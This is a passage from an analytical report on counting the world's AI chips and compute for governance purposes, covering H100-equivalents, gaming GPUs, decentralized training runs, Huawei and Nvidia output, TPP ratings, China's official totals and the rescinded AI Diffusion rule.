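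The database begins in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others. Nvidia had been shipping the A100 since June 2020, so some A100s are missing. Their absence affects a unit count more than a performance count, because the 896,000 A100s that the database does include are 4.5% of the chips in the table but only 1.6% of the performance. The database still counts chips that owners have retired, which raises the count. It leaves out gaming GPUs. The world total includes chips smuggled into China, because they were part of Nvidia's sales.

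Chips also start running well after they are sold. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Nvidia records revenue when hardware reaches its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales through 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Of those, about 16 million were running at the end of the year if installation lags sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lags by two.

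This delay limits the coverage that mechanisms at the reporting level can reach. Even if every running chip in the world had answered pings at the end of 2025, coverage would have been only 60% to 80% of the compute sold.

### The world total

The table's total of 17.4 million H100-equivalents omits the last weeks of 2025, when sales were highest. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives full fourth-quarter figures of 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google and 226,000 for AMD. Replacing the partial entries with these figures raises the total to 20.5 million, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI published in May 2026. The number of chips rises to between 21.0 and 21.5 million, depending on which models were sold in those weeks.

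Other published totals differ mostly because of dates and revisions. The figure of more than 15 million H100-equivalents appeared on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It was a minimum, based on accounts that mostly ended in October, and came before the upward revision of Google's performance. Stanford University's AI Index gives 17.1 million, which is consistent with the same incomplete data. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that number as "17.1 million GPUs" in one paragraph and as the equivalent of 17.1 million high-end chips in another.

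The 20 million figure is especially easy to misread because it is roughly right as a count of both physical chips and H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, the average chip in the stock was about as powerful as one H100, because millions of weaker TPUs, Trainiums and H20s offset the stronger Blackwells.

In the summer of 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centers held about 20 million AI chips and that the number would double roughly every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI gives nine months as the doubling time for the computing power of newly sold chips. The number of chips takes longer to double as long as each generation is more powerful than the last.

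Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says the year ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying the 12 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025 by 2.6 gives about 31 million by mid-2026. If the chips sold in the first half of 2026 averaged 2 to 2.5 H100-equivalents each, there were about 26 million chips by mid-2026.

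| Date | Chips sold to date | H100-equivalents sold to date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About 21 million | About 20 million |
| Mid-2026 | About 26 million | About 31 million |

Both totals are higher now. Google's TPUs alone accounted for about 800,000 new chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in the third quarter of 2026. If 1% of 31 million H100-equivalents is uncovered, that is 310,000, about twice as many as 1% of 15 million.

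### What a plain count is good for

Chip count is the right denominator when each chip takes about the same effort to deal with, regardless of performance. A register, for example, needs one entry per chip, whether the chip is an A100 or a B300. A register of every chip sold by mid-2026 would have about 26 million entries, and a few owners could supply most of them. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Finding the owners of the remaining chips would take longer.

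Inspections also work chip by chip. An inspector can draw serial numbers at random from an owner's declared list and ask to see each chip. If a fraction p of the listed chips is missing, the chance of noticing with n draws is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of a site's chips are missing, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed is nearly the same for a site with 20,000 chips as for one with 200,000, so a few large sites take much less inspection than many small ones.

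The work of tagging depends on whether the tags go on chips, servers or racks. Nvidia's estimated output of 5.9 million chips in 2026 is about 16,000 a day, which a factory could tag as one more step in production. Chips already sold are harder to reach, but they are grouped in servers and racks. At eight to a server, Nvidia's 4 million Hopper chips would fill 500,000 servers, and its 3 million Blackwells would fill about 42,000 racks of 72. Tagging servers and racks would take far fewer visits than tagging chips, but the tag would stay behind if someone removed a chip and sold it.

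## Consumer and gaming GPUs

The count of about 26 million AI chips by mid-2026 omits gaming GPUs, the graphics processors that people buy for desktop and laptop PCs. Gaming GPUs run much the same AI software as data-center chips, though more slowly. Because they outnumber AI chips several times over, adding them to the denominator can change a coverage share far more than any error in the count of AI chips.

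### The stock of gaming GPUs

Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, estimates quarterly shipments of add-in boards, the graphics cards that plug into desktop PCs. *Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) gives the latest figure. TechPowerUp, I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* and others reported the earlier ones. The table shows shipments in millions of boards. Where a quarter's figure is missing, the average of the neighboring quarters appears in brackets.

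| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 8.1 | (8.7) |
| 2025 | 9.2 | 11.7 | (11.6) | 11.5 |
| 2026 | 11.8 | 12.5 | | |

The total is about 103 million boards in two and a half years. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) cautions that boards shipped are not the same as boards sold, and that the firm's data have quality problems. The figures also don't always agree. The latest release reports growth of 10% over the previous quarter, but a rise from 11.8 million to 12.5 million is only 6%.

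Nvidia's gaming revenue, $11.35 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, provides a rough check on the shipment figures. Nvidia's share of board shipments was 88% in the second quarter of 2024, which implies about 31 million Nvidia boards that year. Revenue per board was therefore less than $370, because gaming revenue also includes laptop and console chips. That is plausible for a mid-range product, so the shipment figures are probably not far too low.

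The number of older cards still in use is less certain. In late 2024 the firm forecast an installed base of 119 million boards by 2028, according to TechPowerUp. Its latest forecast is 193 million by 2030. That is a little under five years of shipments at the recent rate, which is a reasonable life for a gaming card, so 193 million is also a rough estimate of the installed base today.

Laptops raise the total further. Peddie (2026), in *Q1'26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, forecasts an installed base of 3 billion PC GPUs by 2029. Most are weak graphics circuits built into a PC's main processor. Peddie also expects 12% of PCs to have separate graphics chips, which would be about 360 million chips.

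The Steam hardware survey, a voluntary monthly poll of users of the largest PC game store, helps estimate how powerful gaming GPUs are. It gives the share of users with each card rather than the number of cards. Through 2025 the most common cards were mid-range models such as Nvidia's RTX 3060 and RTX 4060, which perform roughly 25 and 30 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the mode normally used for training. An RTX 4060 is therefore equivalent to about 0.03 H100s. More powerful cards raise the average, so the high estimate below assumes 50 trillion operations per second.

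| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs | 103 million | 193 million | 360 million |
| Operations per second for each (16-bit) | 25 trillion | 30 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Total operations per second | 2.6 × 10^21 | 5.8 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| H100-equivalents | 2.6 million | 5.8 million | 18 million |

Suppose that a mechanism covers 90% of the world's AI chips and no gaming GPUs, and that the covered chips are of average performance. With 26 million AI chips worth 31 million H100-equivalents, coverage would be:

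| Gaming GPUs in the denominator | Share of chips | Share of performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Low estimate | 18% | 83% |
| Middle estimate | 11% | 76% |
| High estimate | 6% | 57% |

A plain chip count that includes gaming GPUs is a poor way to judge control over AI training, because it mostly measures how many people play PC games. The performance figures deserve more attention, because including gaming GPUs lowers coverage by 14 percentage points even in the middle estimate.

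### The case for leaving them out

Some AI practitioners use gaming GPUs, but Epoch AI excludes them and notes that data-center products have brought in over 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024. The share was about 88% in the fiscal year to January 2025.

However, revenue understates how much computing performance gamers own. An RTX 4060 at its launch price of $299 provides about 100 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar, compared with about 40 billion for an H100 at $25,000. A better argument for excluding gaming GPUs is that little of this performance is usable for frontier training.

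Limited memory is one obstacle to training large models on gaming GPUs. Training a model of 8.6 billion parameters takes roughly 138 gigabytes at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, excluding working data. Two H100s could hold that, but it would take 18 RTX 4060s with 8 gigabytes each. Even the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, has only 32 gigabytes. Nvidia also dropped NVLink from its gaming cards after the RTX 3090 of 2020, so recent ones have no scale-up link for the constant data exchange that large models need.

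Ownership is scattered too. Matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 3.3 million RTX 4060s, most of them in private homes, where they sit idle for much of the day and their owners can switch them off without warning. Volunteer projects have pooled only a small share of such hardware. The largest so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is about 0.04% of the middle estimate above, although gaming cards were slower at the time and the number formats differ.

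Companies also face a contractual obstacle. Since late 2017, the license for Nvidia's gaming drivers has prohibited their use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. This deters large cloud companies but is unlikely to stop anyone already evading export controls.

MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of its research on verifying international AI agreements favors excluding consumer GPUs, at least for now, on the grounds that most GPUs outside the data-center category are not powerful enough to require monitoring. It adds that states would eventually have to adjust what qualifies as AI compute as algorithms improve. The assessment concerns individual chips, so it does not address what many weak chips could do together.

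The Chip Security Act also excludes consumer hardware, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes, so including gaming GPUs in the denominator could only lower the share of compute the bill covers.

### Gaming cards in servers

Some gaming cards end up in data centers. Workshops in China take the processor off an RTX 4090, solder it onto a new board with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24, and add a slimmer cooler so that several cards fit side by side in a server. Eight of these cards have 384 gigabytes in total, enough to run a model with well over 100 billion parameters at two bytes each. The modified cards still lack NVLink, so they are better suited to inference and to training small models than to frontier training runs.

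US export rules have restricted sales of the RTX 4090 to China since late 2023. A denominator that excludes all gaming GPUs would therefore omit some chips that a governance mechanism already covers.

No reliable count of the modified cards exists, but even a million of them would hardly change the global coverage share. An RTX 4090 performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the training mode, a sixth of an H100's rate, so a million would equal about 167,000 H100s, or half a percent of the mid-2026 stock. They could still add a lot to the uncovered compute in China, where Epoch AI's low estimate for smuggled AI chips through 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents.

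Cards in ordinary PCs can also contribute to work that needs little communication. One example is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Generating the attempts often takes more than 90% of the run's time, according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*. In that project, Macs generated the attempts and a data-center GPU updated the model. The Macs' larger memory gave them an advantage over gaming cards.

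### Training over the internet

The strongest reason to count home PCs would be a large training run that used them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train on chips in different places: a large cloud company can link several of its own data centers, or a community can pool its members' hardware over the internet. Only the second could include gaming GPUs, and it depends on methods that cut communication between participants roughly 100-fold.

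The table lists large internet runs from 2025 and 2026. Operations are estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX-107B, July 2025 | 107 billion | – | – | – |
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
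| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Probably data-center servers |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 70 participants, at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B, May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, plus the organizer's |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Home, cloud and marketplace GPUs |

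0G Labs (2026) claims that its DiLoCoX-107B training run is the largest by number of parameters. Its announcement gives no token count, so nobody can calculate the run's compute from it.

The largest run by operations is Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone could join, but that the organizers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, which are data-center chips. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) puts the number of participants at more than 70. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, eight B200s equal about 20 H100s, so even the smallest expected participant would have exceeded the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The run is evidence that small clusters of AI chips matter, but not that gaming cards do.

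Consilience probably also ran on data-center hardware, because its method has each participant hold a full copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone need 80 gigabytes, which is more memory than any gaming card has.

The three runs with consumer cards all came from Pluralis, a company that splits a model into stages so that each participant needs to hold only one. Together they account for about 4% of the operations in the table. Such hardware can be unreliable. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that in some rounds of Node0, a card could combine its updates with only a tenth of its peers.

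Pluralis-8B worked much better. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, found that it processed 63% as many tokens as a group of H100s with the same rated performance would have. It kept running for 40 days through 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

The contributors' cards did only a small part of the work, however. During the run in May, a Pluralis dashboard showed the company providing 92% of the pooled performance and contributors 8%. The pool was then rated at 28,400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 29 H100s, so contributors supplied the equivalent of two or three.

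Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run known in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that the run took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 therefore used about 1,000 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B and 19,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Frontier runs have probably grown since, which would make both ratios larger.

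The hardware used to train Pluralis-8B ran at about 22% of its rated speed. At that rate, a frontier run the size of Grok 4 would need around 9 million RTX 4060 gaming cards running continuously for 100 days, even without any extra loss from splitting the work among so many participants. That is about 5% of the middle estimate of the stock, but more than 5,000 times as many cards as took part in Node0.

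The gap between internet training and frontier training could narrow. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the scale of internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because organizers would struggle to gather enough hardware.

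Progress in 2026 was below the trend. A 20-fold increase on Consilience would be about 6 × 10^24 operations, and Covenant-72B used a twelfth of that. The trillion-parameter run that BlockEden.xyz describes as the network's next goal would be on trend if it used a conventional design and as many tokens as Covenant-72B. It would provide little evidence about gaming cards unless the hardware requirement changed.

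### When to count them

For frontier training, a sensible rule is to include all of a site's chips in the denominator, gaming GPUs included, if their combined performance exceeds a set threshold. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents equals about 530 RTX 4060s or 96 RTX 4090s. This rule would count modified cards in a large Chinese server room but not a card in a home PC. The same rule has to apply to the numerator.

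Cards in home PCs are better reported as a separate total, 2.6 to 18 million H100-equivalents on the estimates above, than added to the main total. The exception is when measuring the coverage of a mechanism meant to control who can run or adapt small models. People already use gaming GPUs to do this, so the denominator for such a mechanism should include them now.

There would be good reason to add home PCs to the measurement if a training run over the internet got most of its computing power from contributors' gaming cards and reached 1% of the compute of the largest frontier run. The 1% threshold is a judgment, but a run that large would be hard to dismiss as a demonstration. That is currently about 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly 200 times the compute used to train Pluralis-8B. If consumer runs grew 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, consumer runs would reach the threshold in just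 under four years. Gaming cards with scale-up links or much more memory would justify an earlier review, as would a training method that let small, poorly connected cards produce a frontier model with far fewer operations.

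## Weighting chips by computing performance

Counting chips equally gives an A100 the same weight as a B300, although the B300 performs about eight times as many 8-bit operations per second. Weighting each chip by its rated performance corrects for this. It also puts the denominator in a unit close to what a training run uses.

Two such measures are in common use. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, and US export controls use total processing performance (TPP). Both start from peak rates without sparsity:

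H100-equivalents = chip's 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the format

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. Multiplying by the bit length offsets the speed that a chip gains from shorter numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. These give 989 × 16 = 15,824 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which differ only because of rounding, so the H100's TPP is 15,832. Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,832 converts it to H100-equivalents.

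Three chips show how the conversion works:

- The H20, Nvidia's downgraded chip for China, has a TPP of 2,368. Dividing by 15,832 gives 0.15, so the 1.5 million H20s in Epoch AI's database are worth only about 224,000 H100s.
- Huawei's Ascend 910B has a usual 16-bit rating of 320 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 320 × 16 = 5,120, or 0.32 H100-equivalents.
- The B300 has a 16-bit rating of 2,500 trillion, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Its TPP at that format is 40,000, or 2.5 H100-equivalents.

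Dividing a chip's rating by the H100's gives an accurate weight only if both ratings are accurate. Published 16-bit ratings for variants of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, so the chip could count as 0.28 to 0.40 H100s. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 H100s by its 8-bit rating, 0.28 by its reported TPP and 0.35 by its 16-bit rating. Epoch AI uses the lowest of these figures.

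### The effect of the number format

Epoch AI chose 8-bit ratings because it believes that developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and that major laboratories also train with them. It adds that the choice seldom matters, since a chip's speed usually doubles when the bit length halves. The B200 fits this pattern. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and its 16-bit rating is 2,250 trillion. Multiplying either figure, in trillions, by its bit length gives a TPP of 36,000.

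The B300's total processing performance (TPP) depends on which precision is used, because Nvidia sped up the chip's 4-bit arithmetic much more than the rest. Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei uses the 4-bit rating of 13,500 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 13,500 by 4 bits gives a TPP of 54,000, so the chip counts as 3.4 H100s instead of 2.5.

Those two figures probably describe slightly different versions of the chip. The 2.5 fits the B300s in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which Nvidia rates about 10% higher than the standalone B300s that fit the 3.4. For the same version, a 4-bit rating raises the figure by about 50%, from 2.5 to 3.8 for the GB300 version or from 2.3 to 3.4 for the standalone one.

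The table uses TPP to convert both kinds of rating. The 4-bit figure for the GB300 version and the ratings for chips due later come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Chip | H100-equivalents at 8 or 16 bits | H100-equivalents at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | – |
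| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 (GB300 version) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Nvidia R200 (Rubin) | 8.8 | 8.8 for training, 12.6 for inference |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.79 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR (due 2027) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 (due 2028) | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit performance as the measure reduces older chips' share of total compute. Blackwell chips supplied about 50% of the 8-bit performance of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. If they were all B300s and no other chip gained from the switch, coverage by a mechanism present in all Blackwell chips and no others would rise from 50% to 60%. The real change would be smaller because many are B200s.

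The number format makes no difference for today's Ascend 950, but by 2027 it will matter for Huawei too. The planned 960PR would count as one H100 at 8 bits and two at 4 bits.

Another problem is that the 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point mode. Dividing its 16-bit rate by the H100's 8-bit rate would give 0.39, half the proper figure. Epoch AI avoids this in its sales data by assuming that the 910C performs 8-bit integer operations at twice its 16-bit rate. Its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia instead divides the 910C's 16-bit rate by the H100's 16-bit rate. Both methods give about 0.79.

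Sparsity can also distort these comparisons. Tom's Hardware lists 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the planned Ascend 960DT and 4,000 trillion for Nvidia's H200, but the H200 figure includes sparsity. Without sparsity, the H200 is rated at about 2,000 trillion, roughly the same as an H100. The Ascend 960DT would therefore roughly match the H200 if Huawei's figure excludes sparsity.

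8-bit ratings are the better choice for now for judging control over frontier training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains its models at 8 bits. The Institute for Progress thought some developers might start using Blackwell's lower-precision features in 2026, but had seen no evidence that any had done so at scale. A second calculation at 4 bits would still be worth publishing, because it would show how much the result depends on the number format.

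### Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026

Weighting chips by performance instead of counting them makes an especially large difference for Huawei. In Epoch AI's 2026 production estimates, Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips are about a quarter of Nvidia's total of 5.9 million. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000, or 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Epoch AI calls its measure TPP, but a footnote explains that it divides 8-bit ratings by the H100's 8-bit rating, with the 16-bit exception for the 910C. It does not use 4-bit ratings. Multiplying out its estimate of Huawei's product mix confirms this:

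| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| All three | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

On this measure, the older 910C scores more than 50% higher than the 950, which Epoch AI describes as Huawei's most powerful chip. Huawei gave the 950 much smaller logic dies, probably because a small die is less likely to contain a defect.

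Nvidia's average of 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip reflects a mix of mainly B300s and Rubins. At 8 bits, a mix of only those two would average 3.9 if about 22% were Rubins. Rating the same mix at 4 bits would raise Nvidia's total to about 29 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's output would fall to 3% of Nvidia's. Huawei's output is so small in either format that the choice has little effect on the comparison.

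Epoch AI states the uncertainty for 2026 as a ratio. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. For earlier years it gives 90% intervals for Huawei alone:

| Year | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |

The 2025 interval is probably too narrow. Even if all 200,000 Ascends in the US Commerce Department's estimate were 910Cs, they would match the computing performance of only about 158,000 H100s, far below the bottom of the range. Epoch AI chose the higher outside estimates, and the interval doesn't account for the chance that this choice was wrong.

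*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports an even larger gap. It argues that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. That claim seems incompatible with Epoch AI's main estimate, since a hundred times 880,000 is 88 million. But it is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate for Ascend chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, in which Nvidia's 2026 output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. The two organizations may therefore disagree more about which Huawei chips to count than about how much Huawei can produce.

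### Rated and achieved performance

Waiting for data keeps chips below their rated speed, and poorly matched software can leave arithmetic units idle even when the data are there. Utilization measures how much of the rating remains:

utilization = operations the model required ÷ (number of chips × rated operations per second × seconds)

A chip's actual performance depends heavily on its workload and is highest when it multiplies large matrices. In SemiAnalysis tests cited by Blablová and Rahman, H100s doing this reached 700 to 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 70% to 75% of their rating.

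Blablová and Rahman infer that the 910C achieves about 80% of its rated speed. They start from DeepSeek's finding that the chip delivered 60% of an H100's performance, and take 60% of the H100's rated speed, which gives 593 trillion operations per second. If DeepSeek was comparing the chip with what an H100 achieves in practice, the 910C would deliver 420 to 450 trillion, only 56% to 60% of its rating. That reading seems at least as natural, so the 80% is weak evidence that Ascends use their arithmetic units better than H100s do.

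Whole training runs achieve much less of the chips' rated performance. Huawei reported about 30% utilization for its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, after its engineers had tuned the run. Pluralis-8B reached 22% utilization, which was 63% of what H100s with the same total rating would have achieved. This implies about 35% for Nvidia's H100s. The two results aren't a fair comparison of the chips, because the models and cluster sizes were very different.

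Failures and restarts take up more of the schedule. Cunningham illustrates this with LongCat 2.0, a model that the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The run needed about 10^25 operations. If the chips were 910Bs, as Cunningham thinks likely, they could have finished in about a week at their full rated speed. His base case is 33 days, which assumes 30% utilization and allows for lost time. Meituan has not published the real duration or utilization, so the 33 days is an estimate.

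Software can matter even more than hardware. In a SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI describes, a GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, at the same response speed for each user. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

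Performance models also need checking against real systems. In Epoch AI's model of one demanding kind of inference, a GB300 has eight times the performance of an H200, compared with about 2.5 times based on 8-bit arithmetic speed. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 delivered about half the throughput Epoch AI's model had predicted.

A gap between chips' rated and achieved performance does not necessarily change a coverage share. If every chip achieved 35% of its rating, that factor would cancel out of the numerator and denominator. The share changes only when covered and uncovered chips differ in utilization. Cunningham's estimates allow a rough test of how much that could matter. He puts a GB300 at about five times an Ascend 950DT in raw arithmetic, 2.9 to 3.3 times in inference, and eight to ten times in training.

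The table applies those ratios to both companies' 2026 output, for a hypothetical mechanism that covers every Nvidia chip and no Huawei chip. Applying the same ratios to every chip model the two companies make is a large simplification.

| Basis of comparison | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|
| Rated arithmetic | 880,000 | 96% |
| Estimated inference performance | 1.3–1.5 million | About 94% |
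| Estimated training performance | 440,000–550,000 | About 98% |

The covered share varies by only four percentage points, but the amount of uncovered compute varies by a factor of about three. Utilization therefore matters more for estimating what an evader could train than for estimating the covered share.

Rated performance still has one practical advantage as a denominator because it stays fixed after the chip leaves the factory, whereas utilization can change. If Huawei's software improved enough to raise utilization from 30% to 45%, every Ascend chip already installed would deliver 50% more computing performance, but shipment records would not show the increase.

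### China's official compute totals

The Chinese government publishes totals and targets for national computing capacity in exaFLOP/s, or 10^18 operations per second. These figures can't be used to directly check estimates built from chip sales because the units don't match. Hanso (2025) reports in *More than Meets the AI* that the national "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program aimed for 300 exaFLOP/s in 2025, measured at 32-bit precision.

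Most AI training uses shorter numbers, and AI chips perform 32-bit arithmetic far more slowly. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit rate. The number of H100s that add up to 300 exaFLOP/s therefore depends on which rating one divides by:

| H100 rating used | Operations per second | H100s needed for 300 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
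| 32-bit | 67 trillion | 4.5 million |
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 303,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 152,000 |

Only the first row matches the target's format, and even that row does not measure China's AI compute, because the program covers far more than AI hardware. According to Hanso, China had 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers in 2023, but only 60 "intelligent computing" centers, the type meant for AI. The ordinary processors in the other centers can add to a 32-bit total but are almost useless for training a large model.

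No fixed factor can convert 32-bit ratings to 8-bit ratings, because the ratio between them varies from chip to chip. The H20 is rated at 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so it equals 0.66 H100s at 32 bits but only 0.15 at 8 bits. A stock of H20s would therefore look more than four times as large on the official 32-bit measure as in 8-bit H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies held roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. China's official target of 300 exaFLOP/s neither supports nor contradicts that figure. Testing the figure would require a breakdown of the official total by chip model, or at least a separate total for AI chips that specifies the number format and how sparsity is treated. It would also require knowing how much of the targeted capacity China had installed.

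### Summed performance as a legal cap

US law briefly used performance totals to limit where AI compute could go. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which set no national caps for the United States and 18 allies and kept the tight restrictions on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It capped most other countries at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) each for 2025 through 2027, not counting chips brought in by specially approved companies.

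The cap had room for about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. It would have had room for only about 14,600 B300s at 54,000 TPP each. If standalone B300s had been counted at their 8-bit rating of about 36,000 TPP, nearly 22,000 would have fit.

A country's total under the cap could leave out some of the AI compute it imported. An exemption for small orders let each recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without counting toward the cap. If 100 companies in one country had each ordered the maximum, they would have received 170,000 H100s in a year, more than three times the national cap.

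The rule also let large cloud companies from the United States or the allied countries apply for a general approval that replaced the national caps with limits on how each company distributed its own AI computing power. Approved companies had to keep at least 75% of it in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

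These limits required a company to keep a record of its own and its subsidiaries' advanced chips worldwide, listing the TPP of each model and the country where each chip was located. Shipment records for one country would have supplied only the numerator of the share.

The ledger also had to track retirements. Suppose a US cloud company owned chips worth 10 billion TPP, of which 700 million, exactly 7%, were in Malaysia. If it scrapped old chips worth 1 billion TPP in Texas, its total would fall to 9 billion and the Malaysian share would rise to 7.8%. Unless it added new chips outside Malaysia, the company would be over the limit without sending any more chips there.

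The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. No company had to check its total compute against the limits, so the rule provided a method for adding up compute but produced no totals.

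## Counting high-bandwidth memory

Rated arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast a chip can generate text. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again. With 16-bit weights, each weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does about one operation for every byte it reads. An H100 needs almost 300 to stay busy, so when it generates text for a single user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle, and memory bandwidth sets the speed:

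tokens per second ≤ total memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Memory capacity sets a separate limit, because the weights have to fit on the chips in the first place.

### One model on two servers

The export rules that shaped the H20 limited arithmetic performance but not memory. The chip is therefore much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has more HBM (96 gigabytes) and higher memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes per second).

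The table compares eight-chip servers running a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes of weights. All the limits are theoretical peaks.

| | Eight H100s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 640 GB | 768 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 26.8 TB/s | 32 TB/s |
| Bandwidth limit for one user, tokens per second | 191 | 229 |
| Arithmetic limit for all users together, tokens per second | 56,500 | 8,500 |
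| Time to process a 10,000-token prompt | 0.18 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

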